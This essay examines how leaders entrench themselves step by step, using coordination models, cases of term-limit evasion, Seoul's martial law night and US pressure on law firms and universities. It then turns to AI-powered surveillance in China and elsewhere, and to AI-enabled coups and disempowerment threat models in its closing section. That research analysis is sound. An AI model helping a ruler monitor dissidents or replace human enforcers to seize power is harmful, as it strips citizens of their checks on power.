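Xi removed his generals without visible resistance. A newly elected leader cannot count on the same, because judges, legislators and journalists can still stop him. He does better to make changes too small to provoke them, which is how gradual entrenchment usually proceeds.

### The price of resisting one step

Suppose a leader plans ten steps, such as packing the electoral commission and forcing older judges to retire, and each harms a citizen by 1 unit. Resisting harms her by 4 units. If enough others join her, resisting stops the current step and all later ones but does not undo earlier ones. It is not worth resisting to stop a single step, but it is worth resisting to stop all ten, which would harm her by 10 units in total. Her choice therefore depends on how likely she thinks the leader is to continue.

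| Step he is about to take | Her loss if he then completes the plan | How sure she must be that he will |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 33% |
| 4th | 7 | 50% |
| 6th | 5 | 75% |
| 7th | 4 | 100% |
| 8th | 3 | Resisting no longer pays |

At the first step, a member of the elite has almost no evidence of a plan to entrench the leader. Each later step gives her more evidence but leaves fewer constitutional limits to defend. In reality, resisting would also become more dangerous, since by the seventh step the leader may have chosen the judges who would try her.

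In *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski (2023) model a government that takes every opportunity to make itself harder to vote out. They ask how a series of steps can end in catastrophe without the victims reacting in time. One of their conditions for a safe democracy is that voters do not find opposing politicians very attractive. This makes sense because people who adore a leader think they lose little when he makes himself hard to replace.

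People also disagree about which step is the serious one. Suppose six of ten legislators could stop the leader by refusing to cooperate, but a different pair would refuse over each of five steps: those affecting the courts, state television, the election law, the police and the central bank. He takes the steps a few months apart. Each time, two legislators object and lose, and he drops them from his party's list. All ten eventually object, but never more than two at a time. If the early objectors had kept their seats and gone on objecting, there would have been six of them by the third step. So the method depends on removing objectors between steps or tiring them out.

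*The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman 2021) draws on sixteen cases and finds that incremental abuses divide and disorient oppositions. It identifies two other causes of backsliding, polarization and the ruler's control of the legislature. Because democracy eroded in all sixteen cases, they cannot show how often small steps succeed. *Why Democracies Survive*, which uses evidence from 1920 to 2019, finds that backsliding has been followed by democratic survival more often than by breakdown, and attributes survival to economic development and party competition.

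### Two groups and one line

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats policing a government as a coordination problem among citizens. The basic model has a ruler and two groups. The ruler can violate one group's rights, and he succeeds unless both groups resist. He can also share what he takes with the other group.

Suppose groups A and B each normally receive 8 units a year. The ruler tries to take 3 from A and give 1 of them to B, and any group that resists uses up 1 unit doing so. If both resist, the ruler fails and each group ends the year with 7. If only A resists, the ruler succeeds, and A ends with 4 and B with 9. B therefore doesn't resist, and A, expecting this, gives in and keeps 5.

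B has a reason to help only if it may need A's help later. Suppose that if B abandons A, A will abandon B in return, and the ruler can then take 3 from each every year. By helping, B loses 2 this year but avoids losing 3 in every later year. B should help if it values each year at least 40 per cent as much as the year before. A ruler who expects both groups to resist will leave both alone. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing because respecting them is in the ruler's own interest.

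Mutual abandonment is an equilibrium too, even for groups that care a great deal about the future. The groups may also fail to resist together because they define a violation differently. If the ruler confiscates large estates, landowners may see theft while tenants see an overdue reform. Weingast argues that citizens find such differences hard to resolve without some means of coordinating. A constitution can provide one by naming the acts that both groups will resist. It then serves as a focal point and can restrain a ruler even where no court could enforce it. The limits it sets need not be those that either group would have chosen, but both must be able to tell when the ruler violates them.

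A ruler can get around a constitution by stopping just short of its limits, by targeting a right so vague that people will argue about whether he has violated it, or by having the limits changed legally.

### Presidents who outstay their terms

Term limits are among the clearest constitutional rules, since anyone can count the years. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley et al., 2020) covers 234 occasions since 2000, across 106 countries, when a president's final term was due to end. It records 60 attempts to get around the limit, of which 20 failed.

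| Main strategy | Attempts | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 15 |
| Have courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 1 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 4 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 0 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 0 |

None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues point out that the Chinese government routinely violates the free-speech clause of its constitution without amending it. Yet when Xi wanted to stay beyond ten years, the party had the legislature remove the term limit, by 2,958 votes out of 2,964. Even a ruler who expected no resistance preferred changing a clear rule to openly breaking it.

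Twelve of the 15 failed amendments met unexpected resistance, and four of those twelve presidents backed down quickly. In Burkina Faso, protesters set fire to the parliament. In Zambia, President Frederick Chiluba withdrew his bill the day before its introduction, when he realized he might lose the vote. Courts stopped far fewer attempts. Versteeg and colleagues credit only Colombia's Constitutional Court with halting one, Álvaro Uribe's 2010 bid for a third term. Courts helped the president stay in 30 per cent of the successful cases.

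They suggest that an amendment gives divided opponents something to rally around, and that presidents misjudge their own popularity because citizens hide their opinions, as in Kuran's theory. The first suggestion fits Weingast's model well, but visibility cannot be the whole explanation. A new constitution is at least as visible as an amendment, and that strategy never failed, though there are only five cases and perhaps only very strong presidents try it.

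The count of failures is also biased. Versteeg and colleagues included informal proposals only if the president took concrete steps and the proposal caused some unrest. A plan that a president quietly dropped because his ministers disliked it would not count, so the data probably overstate the role of public protest relative to that of elites. They say only a few cases were this unclear.

The table also leaves out presidents whom the limit deterred. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted he had wanted to stay on but knew he would never succeed. Some of the other presidents who left on time may have made the same calculation.

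Rulers can remove even clear constitutional limits in steps. In Tajikistan, a 2003 referendum let President Emomali Rahmon run for two more seven-year terms, which could have kept him in office until 2020. In 2016, another referendum exempted him from term limits. Uganda abolished its term limits in 2005 and then, in 2017, the age limit that would have barred President Yoweri Museveni from the next election.

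### Voters who see the breach and accept it

A clear limit does not help if the ruler's supporters see him break it and still prefer to keep him. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested how common this is in the United States. In August and September 2018 they asked 1,691 Americans to make 16 choices each between two invented candidates for a state legislature, and varied the candidates' party, policies and other characteristics at random. In some pairs, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, such as that the governor should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

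On average, taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's vote share from 50 to 38.3 per cent. The loss was only 3.5 points in pairings that resembled real elections, where candidates' policies align with their parties. When the undemocratic candidate belonged to the respondent's own party, support fell from 63.1 to 54.8 per cent, so about 13 per cent of those who would otherwise have backed their party's candidate did not. Democrats and Republicans behaved almost identically, and both judged the other party's candidates more harshly than their own.

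Graham and Svolik explain this with a model in which a voter weighs policy against democratic principles. Voters close to the midpoint between two candidates will support whichever one respects the rules. The width of this group's range on the policy scale is

δ / (a × D)

where δ is the weight voters put on democracy, a the weight they put on policy, and D the distance between the candidates' platforms. With the values they use as an illustration (δ = 2, a = 8, D = 0.4), the range is 0.625 wide. If voters were spread evenly between −1 and 1, about 31 per cent of them would be in it. Doubling the distance between the platforms would halve this to about 16 per cent, even though nobody would care any less about democracy.

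Most respondents knew the positions were undemocratic, since they had correctly rated them that way one to three weeks earlier. The candidates were hypothetical, so respondents had no reason to fear them. Many therefore seem to have sincerely preferred an undemocratic candidate from their own party. Revealing everyone's opinions would not remove such a leader, because the problem is a conflict of preferences rather than a coordination failure.

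Choosing between invented candidates is easy and has no consequences, so people might behave differently in a real election. Graham and Svolik therefore looked at a special election in Montana in May 2017. The day before the vote, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Most of the state's voters vote by post, and those who had already done so could not react. Graham and Svolik compared them with people who voted on the day and found that voters punished him by voting for the other party only in politically moderate precincts. Gianforte won by 50.2 to 44.1 per cent.

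A loss of 3.5 points would defeat a candidate who would otherwise win 52 per cent of the vote, but it would make little difference to a leader whose party usually wins by twenty points. Divided voters also do not explain every case of entrenchment. In its comparison of countries where democracy has declined, the Carnegie Endowment regards polarization more as a contributing condition than as the core driver of the decline.

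### Seoul, 3 December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on live television without warning, rather than proceeding by small steps. It was the country's first declaration of martial law since 1980. The opposition held 192 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly and had been blocking his policies.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 10:30 pm | Yoon announces martial law on television |
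| By 11 pm | The leader of Yoon's own party, Han Dong-hoon, calls the declaration wrong, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, asks citizens in a live video to come to the Assembly |
| 11 pm | A military decree bans all political activity, including the Assembly's; police block its gates, and legislators climb the fence |
| About 11:50 pm | Helicopters begin landing special forces beside the building |
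| After 12:30 am | Soldiers break windows to get in, and staff block corridors with furniture |
| About 1 am | The 190 legislators present vote unanimously to end martial law |
| After the vote | Soldiers begin to leave |
| About 4:30 am | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law, and the cabinet approves |

Article 77 of South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all legislators demands it. Everyone opposed to Yoon therefore knew where to go and that 151 votes would be enough. The broadcast also made the breach common knowledge within minutes. The legislators and the citizens outside the gates did not have to agree about Yoon's earlier conduct or his policies, because they all found sending soldiers into parliament unacceptable.

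Some soldiers reacted to the same line. Officers controlling Seoul's airspace delayed the helicopters by withholding clearance. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun later testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said that citizens' resistance and the half-hearted conduct of soldiers and police had allowed the legislators to vote. If the troops had arrived an hour earlier and obeyed more energetically, the vote might not have happened.

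The cabinet did not stop Yoon. Shortly before the broadcast, he called 11 of its members to his office. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that several of them, including the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, testified that he had told them his decision instead of inviting them to discuss it. He called nine others too late or not at all. Each minister in the room knew what the others knew, but the constitution requires only that the cabinet deliberate, so they could not stop him by a vote.

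Weingast's model explains that night better than the days after it. Eighteen members of Yoon's party joined the vote against martial law, although the opposition did not need them. On 7 December, almost the entire party walked out of the impeachment vote and the motion failed. Impeachment passed a week later with 204 votes, four more than necessary. Much like Graham and Svolik's partisan voters, politicians who agreed that Yoon had crossed a line still disagreed about giving up the presidency to their rivals.

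In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The court found that he had sent troops to paralyse parliament and arrest leading politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). Yoon maintains that he only wanted to warn the opposition about its abuse of legislative power. The appeals court will give its verdict on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). In a separate case, the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence in July 2026, partly for denying ministers their right to deliberate and using his guards to resist arrest.

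The courts also punished people who had helped him. ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) reports sentences of 15 years for the prime minister and 30 for the defence minister. The justice minister, Park Sung-jae, had told an official to check how much room the prisons had. An appeals court cut his sentence from 25 years to nine, but The Korea Times' *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years over martial law* (2026) reports that it still found he had played a key role in an insurrection. The next minister to receive such an order has more reason to expect that he will be punished for obeying if the attempt fails.

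### American law firms and universities

In March and April 2025 President Donald Trump signed executive orders against five large American law firms. The orders threatened the firms' security clearances, their access to federal buildings and their clients' government contracts. They accused the firms of bringing partisan lawsuits and, in several cases, of discriminating through diversity programmes. People disagree about whether the orders were an attempt at entrenchment or a lawful effort to end abuses, but the firms faced a coordination problem in either case.

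One of the five, Paul Weiss, reached a deal within a week. It promised $40 million in free legal work for causes that the administration also supported, and Trump withdrew the order. Eight more firms made deals before he had signed any order against them, which brought the total promised to almost $1 billion. The other four firms with orders against them sued, and four different federal judges struck down the orders in May and June 2025.

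Paul Weiss's chairman, Brad Karp, told his staff that the order could have destroyed the firm. He argued that even winning in court would not have helped, because clients would still have seen the firm as an enemy of the administration. He had hoped that other firms would support Paul Weiss, but some had tried to take its clients and lawyers instead. The firms that sued said that the orders violated the Constitution and that giving in would compromise their duty to represent all their clients. Hundreds of smaller firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie, the first firm to sue, but very few of the largest firms did.

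In Weingast's terms, the firms that Trump had left alone could gain from the trouble of those he had singled out. He also dealt with firms one by one, so they never all had to respond on the same day. But the comparison with the ten ministers is limited, because a firm could win in court by itself. A judge had blocked much of the order against Perkins Coie eight days before Paul Weiss settled. A single firm could not stop its clients from leaving, however, and keeping them would have been much easier if all the large firms had refused to make deals. The firms that settled also tended to rely more on corporate work that needs federal approval, so some may have settled because they had more to lose.

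The government appealed all four rulings. In November, the former solicitor general Paul Clement thought the administration might go to the Supreme Court, especially if the appeals judges disagreed (Simson, 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*). That month a judge also ordered the White House to produce its records on the orders and the deals (Knezevich, 2026, *White House Ordered To Provide Docs On BigLaw Deals*).

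The firms that settled may not have done badly. Masnick (2026), a harsh critic of the deals, acknowledges in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* that the legal writer David Lat thought they had not fared that poorly, and that it is uncertain how much of the promised work they did. He also cites Lat's finding that large firms are mostly missing from the many lawsuits against the administration's policies. If the orders caused this, much of the harm falls on people who need such a firm and cannot hire one, and a firm deciding whether to settle has little reason to consider that harm.

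Universities split in a similar way. In March 2025, the administration cancelled $400 million in grants and contracts to Columbia University, accusing it of failing to protect Jewish students. Columbia accepted many of the administration's demands and in July agreed to pay more than $220 million. It said the agreement restored its research funding and preserved its independence in hiring, admissions and teaching. Harvard rejected a longer list of demands in April, saying that no government should dictate what a private university teaches or whom it admits and hires. The administration froze more than $2 billion of its grants, and Harvard sued. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that the cuts were illegal, partly because they were retaliation for protected speech. The government appealed.

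That October the administration sent nine universities the same "compact," which offered preference in federal funding in return for changes to admissions, tuition and campus speech. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology refused first, and within about ten days six more had refused publicly. The universities were now responding to one public text at the same time, and each refusal made the next one safer. But the threat was also weaker than the one Columbia faced, since the compact offered an advantage and Columbia had already lost its grants when it gave in. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the difference in response was due to coordination.

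## Surveillance of citizens and elites with AI

When the nine universities received the compact, each could see the others refuse it. A ruler would rather prevent the first refusal, so he needs to know who is likely to make it. Secret police have always tried to find this out, and AI lets them do it with fewer people because software can recognize faces, follow movements and read messages.

Surveillance changes the models in four ways. It increases the expected punishment for a failed attempt to oust the ruler, lets him remove his boldest opponents before they act, shows him opinions that citizens still hide from one another, and lets him watch his own officials.

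### What surveillance changes in the models

In the global-games formula θ* = b/(b + k), b is the gain from a successful revolt and k is the average loss from a failed one, which depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose b is 1 and a protester whom the police identify after a failed revolt loses 8. If the police identify one protester in eight, k is 1 and θ* is 0.5. If cameras let them identify half, k rises to 4 and θ* falls to 0.2, although the punishment is no harsher.

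Cameras also make large crowds less safe for protesters. If the police can arrest 500 people in an evening, the risk of arrest is one in two in a crowd of 1,000 and one in 200 in a crowd of 100,000. With footage and facial recognition, they can keep making arrests for months. Each person who joins then does less to protect the next, which weakens a protest cascade.

Detaining one person before he acts can prevent a revolt without changing anyone's opinion. In the ten-citizen country, after the second citizen's bad encounter with the police, the thresholds are 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent, and nine people revolt. If the police detain the citizen with a threshold of 0 before he speaks, nobody revolts, because the lowest remaining threshold is 10 per cent and open opposition is zero. If they detain the fifth citizen by mistake, four of the other nine still revolt.

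A real country has many people who would act alone. If there are 100 of them and the police have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, about ten remain free. Even if that chance is 99 per cent, the police have only a 37 per cent chance of finding them all. Arrests can therefore keep open dissent too small to bring out more cautious people, but they are unlikely to end it.

The ruler can also use surveillance as an opinion poll whose results only he sees. He learns how close he is to losing power, while each minister still thinks he may be the only opponent. This knowledge would make him less likely to lose the wager that Slantchev and Matush describe, in which a ruler eases repression because he overestimates his support.

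Finally, surveillance can stop officials from conspiring. Suppose a minister needs five colleagues to remove the leader, and will try only if he has at least a 40 per cent chance of success. All five would agree if he approached them one at a time, but the leader has a 10 per cent chance of discovering each conversation. The plot then stays secret 59 per cent of the time, so the minister goes ahead. If phone monitoring raises the chance of discovering each conversation to 20 per cent, the plot stays secret only 33 per cent of the time, so he doesn't try.

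### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI reduces unrest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. They identified 28,023 contracts in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. One contract required a system covering at least 30 million people in Heilongjiang province.

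The researchers first tested whether unrest leads to purchases. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid growth, could have caused both increases. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect using only the part of unrest predicted by local weather on days with unrest elsewhere in China. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. Security agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest.

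It is harder to establish whether the purchases reduce later unrest, because agencies buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore measured how much unrest rose when the weather favoured it. In prefectures where security agencies had bought one standard deviation more AI, the effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where the agencies had bought both AI and cameras, it was smaller by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also made no difference, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects better-run local governments.

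The evidence is good but not conclusive. The weather was beyond anyone's control, but AI was not randomly assigned to prefectures. In the baseline version, the reduction of a quarter barely meets the loosest conventional standard of statistical significance, though the evidence is stronger with some added controls. The unrest data come from news reports, and only about a quarter of the events were protests. The rest were public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. The researchers found similar results for all three types of event, which they take as a sign that censorship does not explain the pattern.

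The study cannot show whether unrest fell because people were afraid or because the police stopped organizers in advance. It also concerns mostly local disputes, and preventing these does not necessarily prevent a national revolt. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

They also found that two years after a first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49 per cent more software, including commercial products, and that such contracts roughly tripled the likelihood that a company would begin to export. Other rulers can therefore buy software that Chinese security spending after local unrest helped to fund.

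### From handouts to arrests

A ruler can discourage revolt by making people better off or by arresting those who would start it. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that the choice depends on whether the ruler can tell radical opponents from moderate ones. If he cannot, he spends money on welfare and public services for everyone, which does not win over the radicals but keeps the moderates from joining them. If he can, arresting the radicals is cheaper. In the ten-citizen country, he needs to detain only one person instead of raising the thresholds of many discontented people.

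Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system. Its first phase built databases of the population, tracked identity cards in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and monitored websites for sensitive keywords. In 2006, the Ministry of Public Security gave awards to about 40 prefectures for completing this phase. Xu compared changes in county spending in these prefectures with changes in the other 280 or so, which he assumes finished later.

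| Annual spending per county | Change after 2005, relative to counties without the finished system (million yuan) |
|---|---|
| Police, prosecutors and courts | +28.8 |
| Welfare | −30.7 |
| Agriculture | −9.9 |
| Education | −4.3 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Welfare spending grew more slowly in counties where the police had the system. Spending on the police, prosecutors and courts rose 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more in those counties, depending on the method. The combined shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture was about 60 per cent larger than the extra security spending, so Xu doubts that it simply crowded out the rest.

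The second phase added street cameras, which came into operation in about 660 pilot counties in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared these counties with others using a list of 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017. The average county detained 0.13 people a year, and the cameras added about 0.1, nearly doubling the number. When he left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, the estimate was between 0.04 and 0.11.

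The arrest data are stronger evidence than the spending data, because the staggered introduction of cameras makes it easier to rule out other causes. The spending data cover only two years after the first phase, and police forces that won awards may have differed from others in ways that also brought them more money. Xu also found that harvests of grain and oil crops grew more slowly in the pilot counties, but this is weak evidence that governments had withdrawn help from farmers, since many things affect a harvest. By 2017, the pilot counties no longer detained more people than the others. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but he could not test either explanation.

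Xu's results suggest that a ruler who can identify discontented citizens may stop trying to please them. Some researchers had hoped that rulers who learned more about public opinion would instead respond with better policies.

### Informers and cameras

Before digital surveillance, secret police relied on informers, which served rulers less well. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had roughly 90,000 staff and 180,000 informers in 1989. The government fell even though the Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition.

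*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), by Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, compares places on either side of East German district borders, because some Stasi district offices recruited more informers than others. After reunification, people in places that had had more informers trusted one another and public institutions less. These places also had lower incomes, less self-employment and more exposure to unemployment. Distrust should help a ruler, since people who expect a colleague to report them won't approach that colleague about resisting. But the study measured trust after the regime had gone and did not test whether distrust had made revolt less likely.

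Surveillance seems to have provoked opposition in Poland. In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (2022), Anselm Hager and Krzysztof Krakowski used formerly secret files to show that communities with secret police officers were more likely to protest, though they engaged in less sabotage. Because the secret police may have gone where they expected protest, Hager and Krakowski also used the assignment of Catholic priests who spied for the regime, which they argue had little to do with local politics. They conclude that surveillance made people angry and gave them a reason to show which side they were on.

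Preference falsification usually means hiding one's opposition to a regime, but Hager and Krakowski's explanation gives people a reason to show it. In a village where everyone suspects their neighbours of informing, silence may look like collaboration, and villagers can prove their loyalty to one another by protesting openly. Sabotage does not prove loyalty in this way because it has to stay secret.

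Cameras may not cause the same anger, since there is no neighbour or priest for people to resent. Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022) summarizes later work in which Xu combined experiments with a nationally representative survey and a natural experiment based on the 2015 explosion in Tianjin. He found that digital and in-person surveillance both discourage political participation, but digital surveillance is less intrusive and can expand without much resistance.

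People may object more to surveillance once they know the state intends to use it for control. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, surveyed more than 2,000 people in China about four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with cameras in public places. They told some respondents about this intention, and argue that people weigh the risk of control against benefits such as safety. As with the questions about Xi, respondents who fear surveillance may say they accept it.

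Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that people follow rules more carefully when they know the state is watching, but that this effect fades as they get used to surveillance and learn what they can get away with. If so, a short study of a new surveillance system would overstate its lasting effect.

### A model of self-censorship

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models people who decide how much dissent to express. Each person has a desired level of dissent δ, between 0 and 1, and a boldness β, which measures how much they value saying what they think. The authority sets a level of surveillance ν, a severity of punishment ψ, and a tolerance τ, below which it punishes no dissent. It notices dissent of size a with probability ν + (1 − ν)a, so it is more likely to notice louder dissent.

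In one version, the punishment is the same for every offence. A person whose desired dissent exceeds τ then either says everything he thinks or cuts back to exactly τ. He speaks freely only if β is greater than (1 − ν)ψ and

δ > (βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ)

The values below are invented. Everyone has a boldness of 2, and the authority's tolerance is 0.1.

| Surveillance (ν) | Severity (ψ) | Who defies the authority |
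|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | People with δ above 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 1 | People with δ above 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | People with δ above 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | People with δ above 0.79 |
| 0.6 | 2 | Nobody |

More surveillance silences more people, but if the punishment is mild, the most discontented keep speaking even under perfect surveillance. With these numbers, the severity of punishment matters more than the amount of surveillance. The moderately discontented fall silent first, so the remaining critics are the radicals, whom others are most likely to discount.

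If the punishment grows with the offence, the pattern reverses. When severity ψ is 3 and surveillance ν is 0.2, people with a desired dissent of up to 0.34 say what they think, and everyone more discontented stops at 0.34. If surveillance rises to 0.6, that limit falls to 0.13. People still make small complaints because these are hard to notice and are punished lightly when noticed.

Daymude and colleagues also simulate an authority that does not know how 100,000 citizens will respond. In each round it slightly changes its tolerance, surveillance, or severity of punishment, and keeps the change if the combined cost of dissent and punishment falls. In one typical run it began with low tolerance and weak enforcement, then raised its tolerance until it allowed all dissent, because punishing most of the population would have cost too much. Then it gradually lowered its tolerance while raising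 surveillance and severity. People gave up a little dissent at a time, and the authority punished on a large scale only when few defiant people remained. After 5,000 rounds there was almost no open dissent.

This is another form of gradual entrenchment. An authority can always silence everyone without having to punish anyone if it tolerates no dissent, sees everything and threatens a severe enough penalty. But an authority that moves by small steps does not always reach that point. When citizens were bold enough on average and their discontent was moderate, it usually settled on tolerating nearly all dissent. Defiance therefore matters most early on, when punishing it is still a heavy burden on the authority.

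The model omits most of what makes a ruler fall. Its citizens do not react to one another, so dissent cannot cascade, and the authority cannot lose power. The authority's threats are always credible, which assumes that someone will carry them out. The evidence is mostly illustrative. Visits to Wikipedia articles on sensitive topics fell after the 2013 revelations about American online surveillance, which is consistent with the model but also with almost any theory in which people dislike being watched. A more specific prediction, that Russia's newer internet controls will cause more self-censorship than China's, all else equal, remains untested.

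### What language models add

The first phase of the Golden Shield searched for keywords, which people can avoid by using puns or code words. A language model can classify messages by their meaning. Suppose a million people each write 1,000 words a day. Reading everything would take more than 8,000 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. At an assumed price of 10 US cents per million tokens (about 750,000 words), a language model could read it all for around $130 a day. A government that can collect messages in readable form therefore no longer has to choose whose to read, as the Stasi did with letters.

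Governments already use software to judge political speech. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) cites reports that Russia's Oculus project automatically detects banned content and that Iranian agencies have used language-processing tools to estimate public attitudes.

The best-documented cases of surveillance with language models come from reports by the companies that sell them. According to Hussain, in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that it traced to China and that had used ChatGPT to debug code for a social-media monitoring tool. The tool was meant to find human rights demonstrations and pass information about them to the Chinese authorities. The users also drafted sales pitches saying the results could go to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents who monitor protests abroad, and they analysed screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests.

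OpenAI reported further cases that October, including a user who had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people with police records. In February 2026, the company described an account linked to Chinese law enforcement whose user had kept records of a campaign to intimidate dissidents abroad.

In these cases the chatbot helped people write code, proposals and reports. Sales pitches are weak evidence that a tool worked. The cases come only from users who chose an American product that its maker monitors. A security agency that runs an open model on its own computers would not be monitored this way, so the public record probably understates the use of language models for political surveillance.

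Democracies also use AI systems that a ruler could turn against his opponents. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform and Russia's Sfera. They found centralized government data, weak rules against misuse and poorly followed safeguards in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected the features that enable abuse to differ sharply between the two. In Moscow, the police have used facial recognition in the metro to stop activists before expected protests, much as a ruler might detain the citizen with a threshold of 0. A newly elected leader who wants to entrench himself may not need to build such a system, because previous governments have already bought one for ordinary policing.

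### Misleading data and mistaken arrests

Software that predicts dissent learns from what people have said and done. Frightened people change their behaviour, so the more harshly a ruler punishes dissent, the less the software can learn about who opposes him. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the digital dictator's dilemma.

In Daymude and colleagues' model, when punishment grows with the offence and surveillance is 0.2, a person with a desired dissent of 0.4 and another with a desired dissent of 1 both express 0.34. No software could tell them apart from what they say, so a ruler who makes everyone look moderate also loses the means of finding the radicals.

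Xu acknowledges the problem and suggests that governments can limit it by hiding repression so that people remain candid. But hidden punishment deters fewer people. A ruler can compromise by publicizing a few arrests, as Xu suggests, but he then gives up some deterrence and some honest data.

Travel and phone records are harder to falsify than words. A critic can write nothing online, but he still has to buy train tickets and carry a phone, and the records of these show whom he meets. Yang's argument is stronger for software that analyzes speech than for software that tracks movements. The Chinese studies suggest that the software's errors were not large enough to cancel its effect on local unrest and arrests, but they do not measure how often it is right.

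Even accurate software makes many mistakes when it searches for a rare type of person. Suppose 30,000 people in a database of 30 million, the size required in Heilongjiang, would organize a protest. Software that flags 99 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else would pick out 29,700 organizers and almost 300,000 other people, so about ten of every eleven people flagged would not be organizers. Hussain cites reports that China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which links identity cards to physical characteristics and looks for signs of instability, has led officials to act on uncertain predictions of this kind.

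A ruler may not mind mistaken arrests, since they also frighten people. But in the ten-citizen country, a bad encounter with the police lowered the second citizen's threshold and started the revolt. The Polish evidence suggests this can happen on a larger scale. No study has yet compared how many revolts AI-guided arrests prevent with how many they provoke.

Organizers can use AI too. In 2019, a protester in Hong Kong built a facial-recognition tool to identify police officers. The risk of being identified could make officers more reluctant to use force if they expect the government to fall. Language models can draft leaflets and translate them into minority languages. The studies that linked social networks and mobile phones to more protest do not show whether rulers or organizers gain more from AI. Rulers have the advantage of holding the identity records needed to match faces to names,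 and in China the ruler can also influence what the models will help people write.

### Watching the officials

Much less evidence exists on surveillance of elites than of citizens, perhaps because purges leave fewer public records than police contracts do. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 on a system called Zero Trust, which compared officials' finances and property across government databases to detect corruption rather than disloyalty. It had helped catch more than 8,700 officials since 2012, but it covered only about 30 counties and cities, and several local governments had switched it off.

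Local officials could switch off the system that monitored them because they ran it. They have less reason to obstruct systems that monitor citizens, which may help explain why those spread faster. A ruler can get around local obstruction by having a small central agency monitor officials. But this creates a guardianship dilemma based on information rather than military force, because the agency's head would know which ministers are disloyal, perhaps before the ruler does, and could decide whether to tell him.

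AI could ease the dilemma by reducing the number of people involved. Beraja and colleagues found that local police hired fewer people in the year after buying facial-recognition AI, and that more of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Xu suggests that surveillance prevents mass protest, which makes a ruler less dependent on soldiers and so lowers the risk of a military coup. He leaves this idea for future research, and the fall of East Germany is a reason for caution.

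## Replacing human enforcers with AI

A ruler who can watch everyone still needs people to make arrests. Those people can abandon him, as army units did in Bucharest in 1989, or stall, as soldiers did in Seoul in 2024. If machines did this work, he would have fewer people to fear, and perhaps eventually none.

### The argument

Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) sets out this danger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone plots to seize power. Both arguments need four premises: rulers depend on the cooperation of many people, AI could do what those people do, the AI would serve someone other than the public, and the people it replaces would not stop this in time.

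Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads some power through society whatever the law says. Kulveit and colleagues add that people influence states and economies deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and also without trying, because states and economies have so far needed their labour to function. A state funded by taxes on wages needs its workers, but one funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to let citizens have a say.

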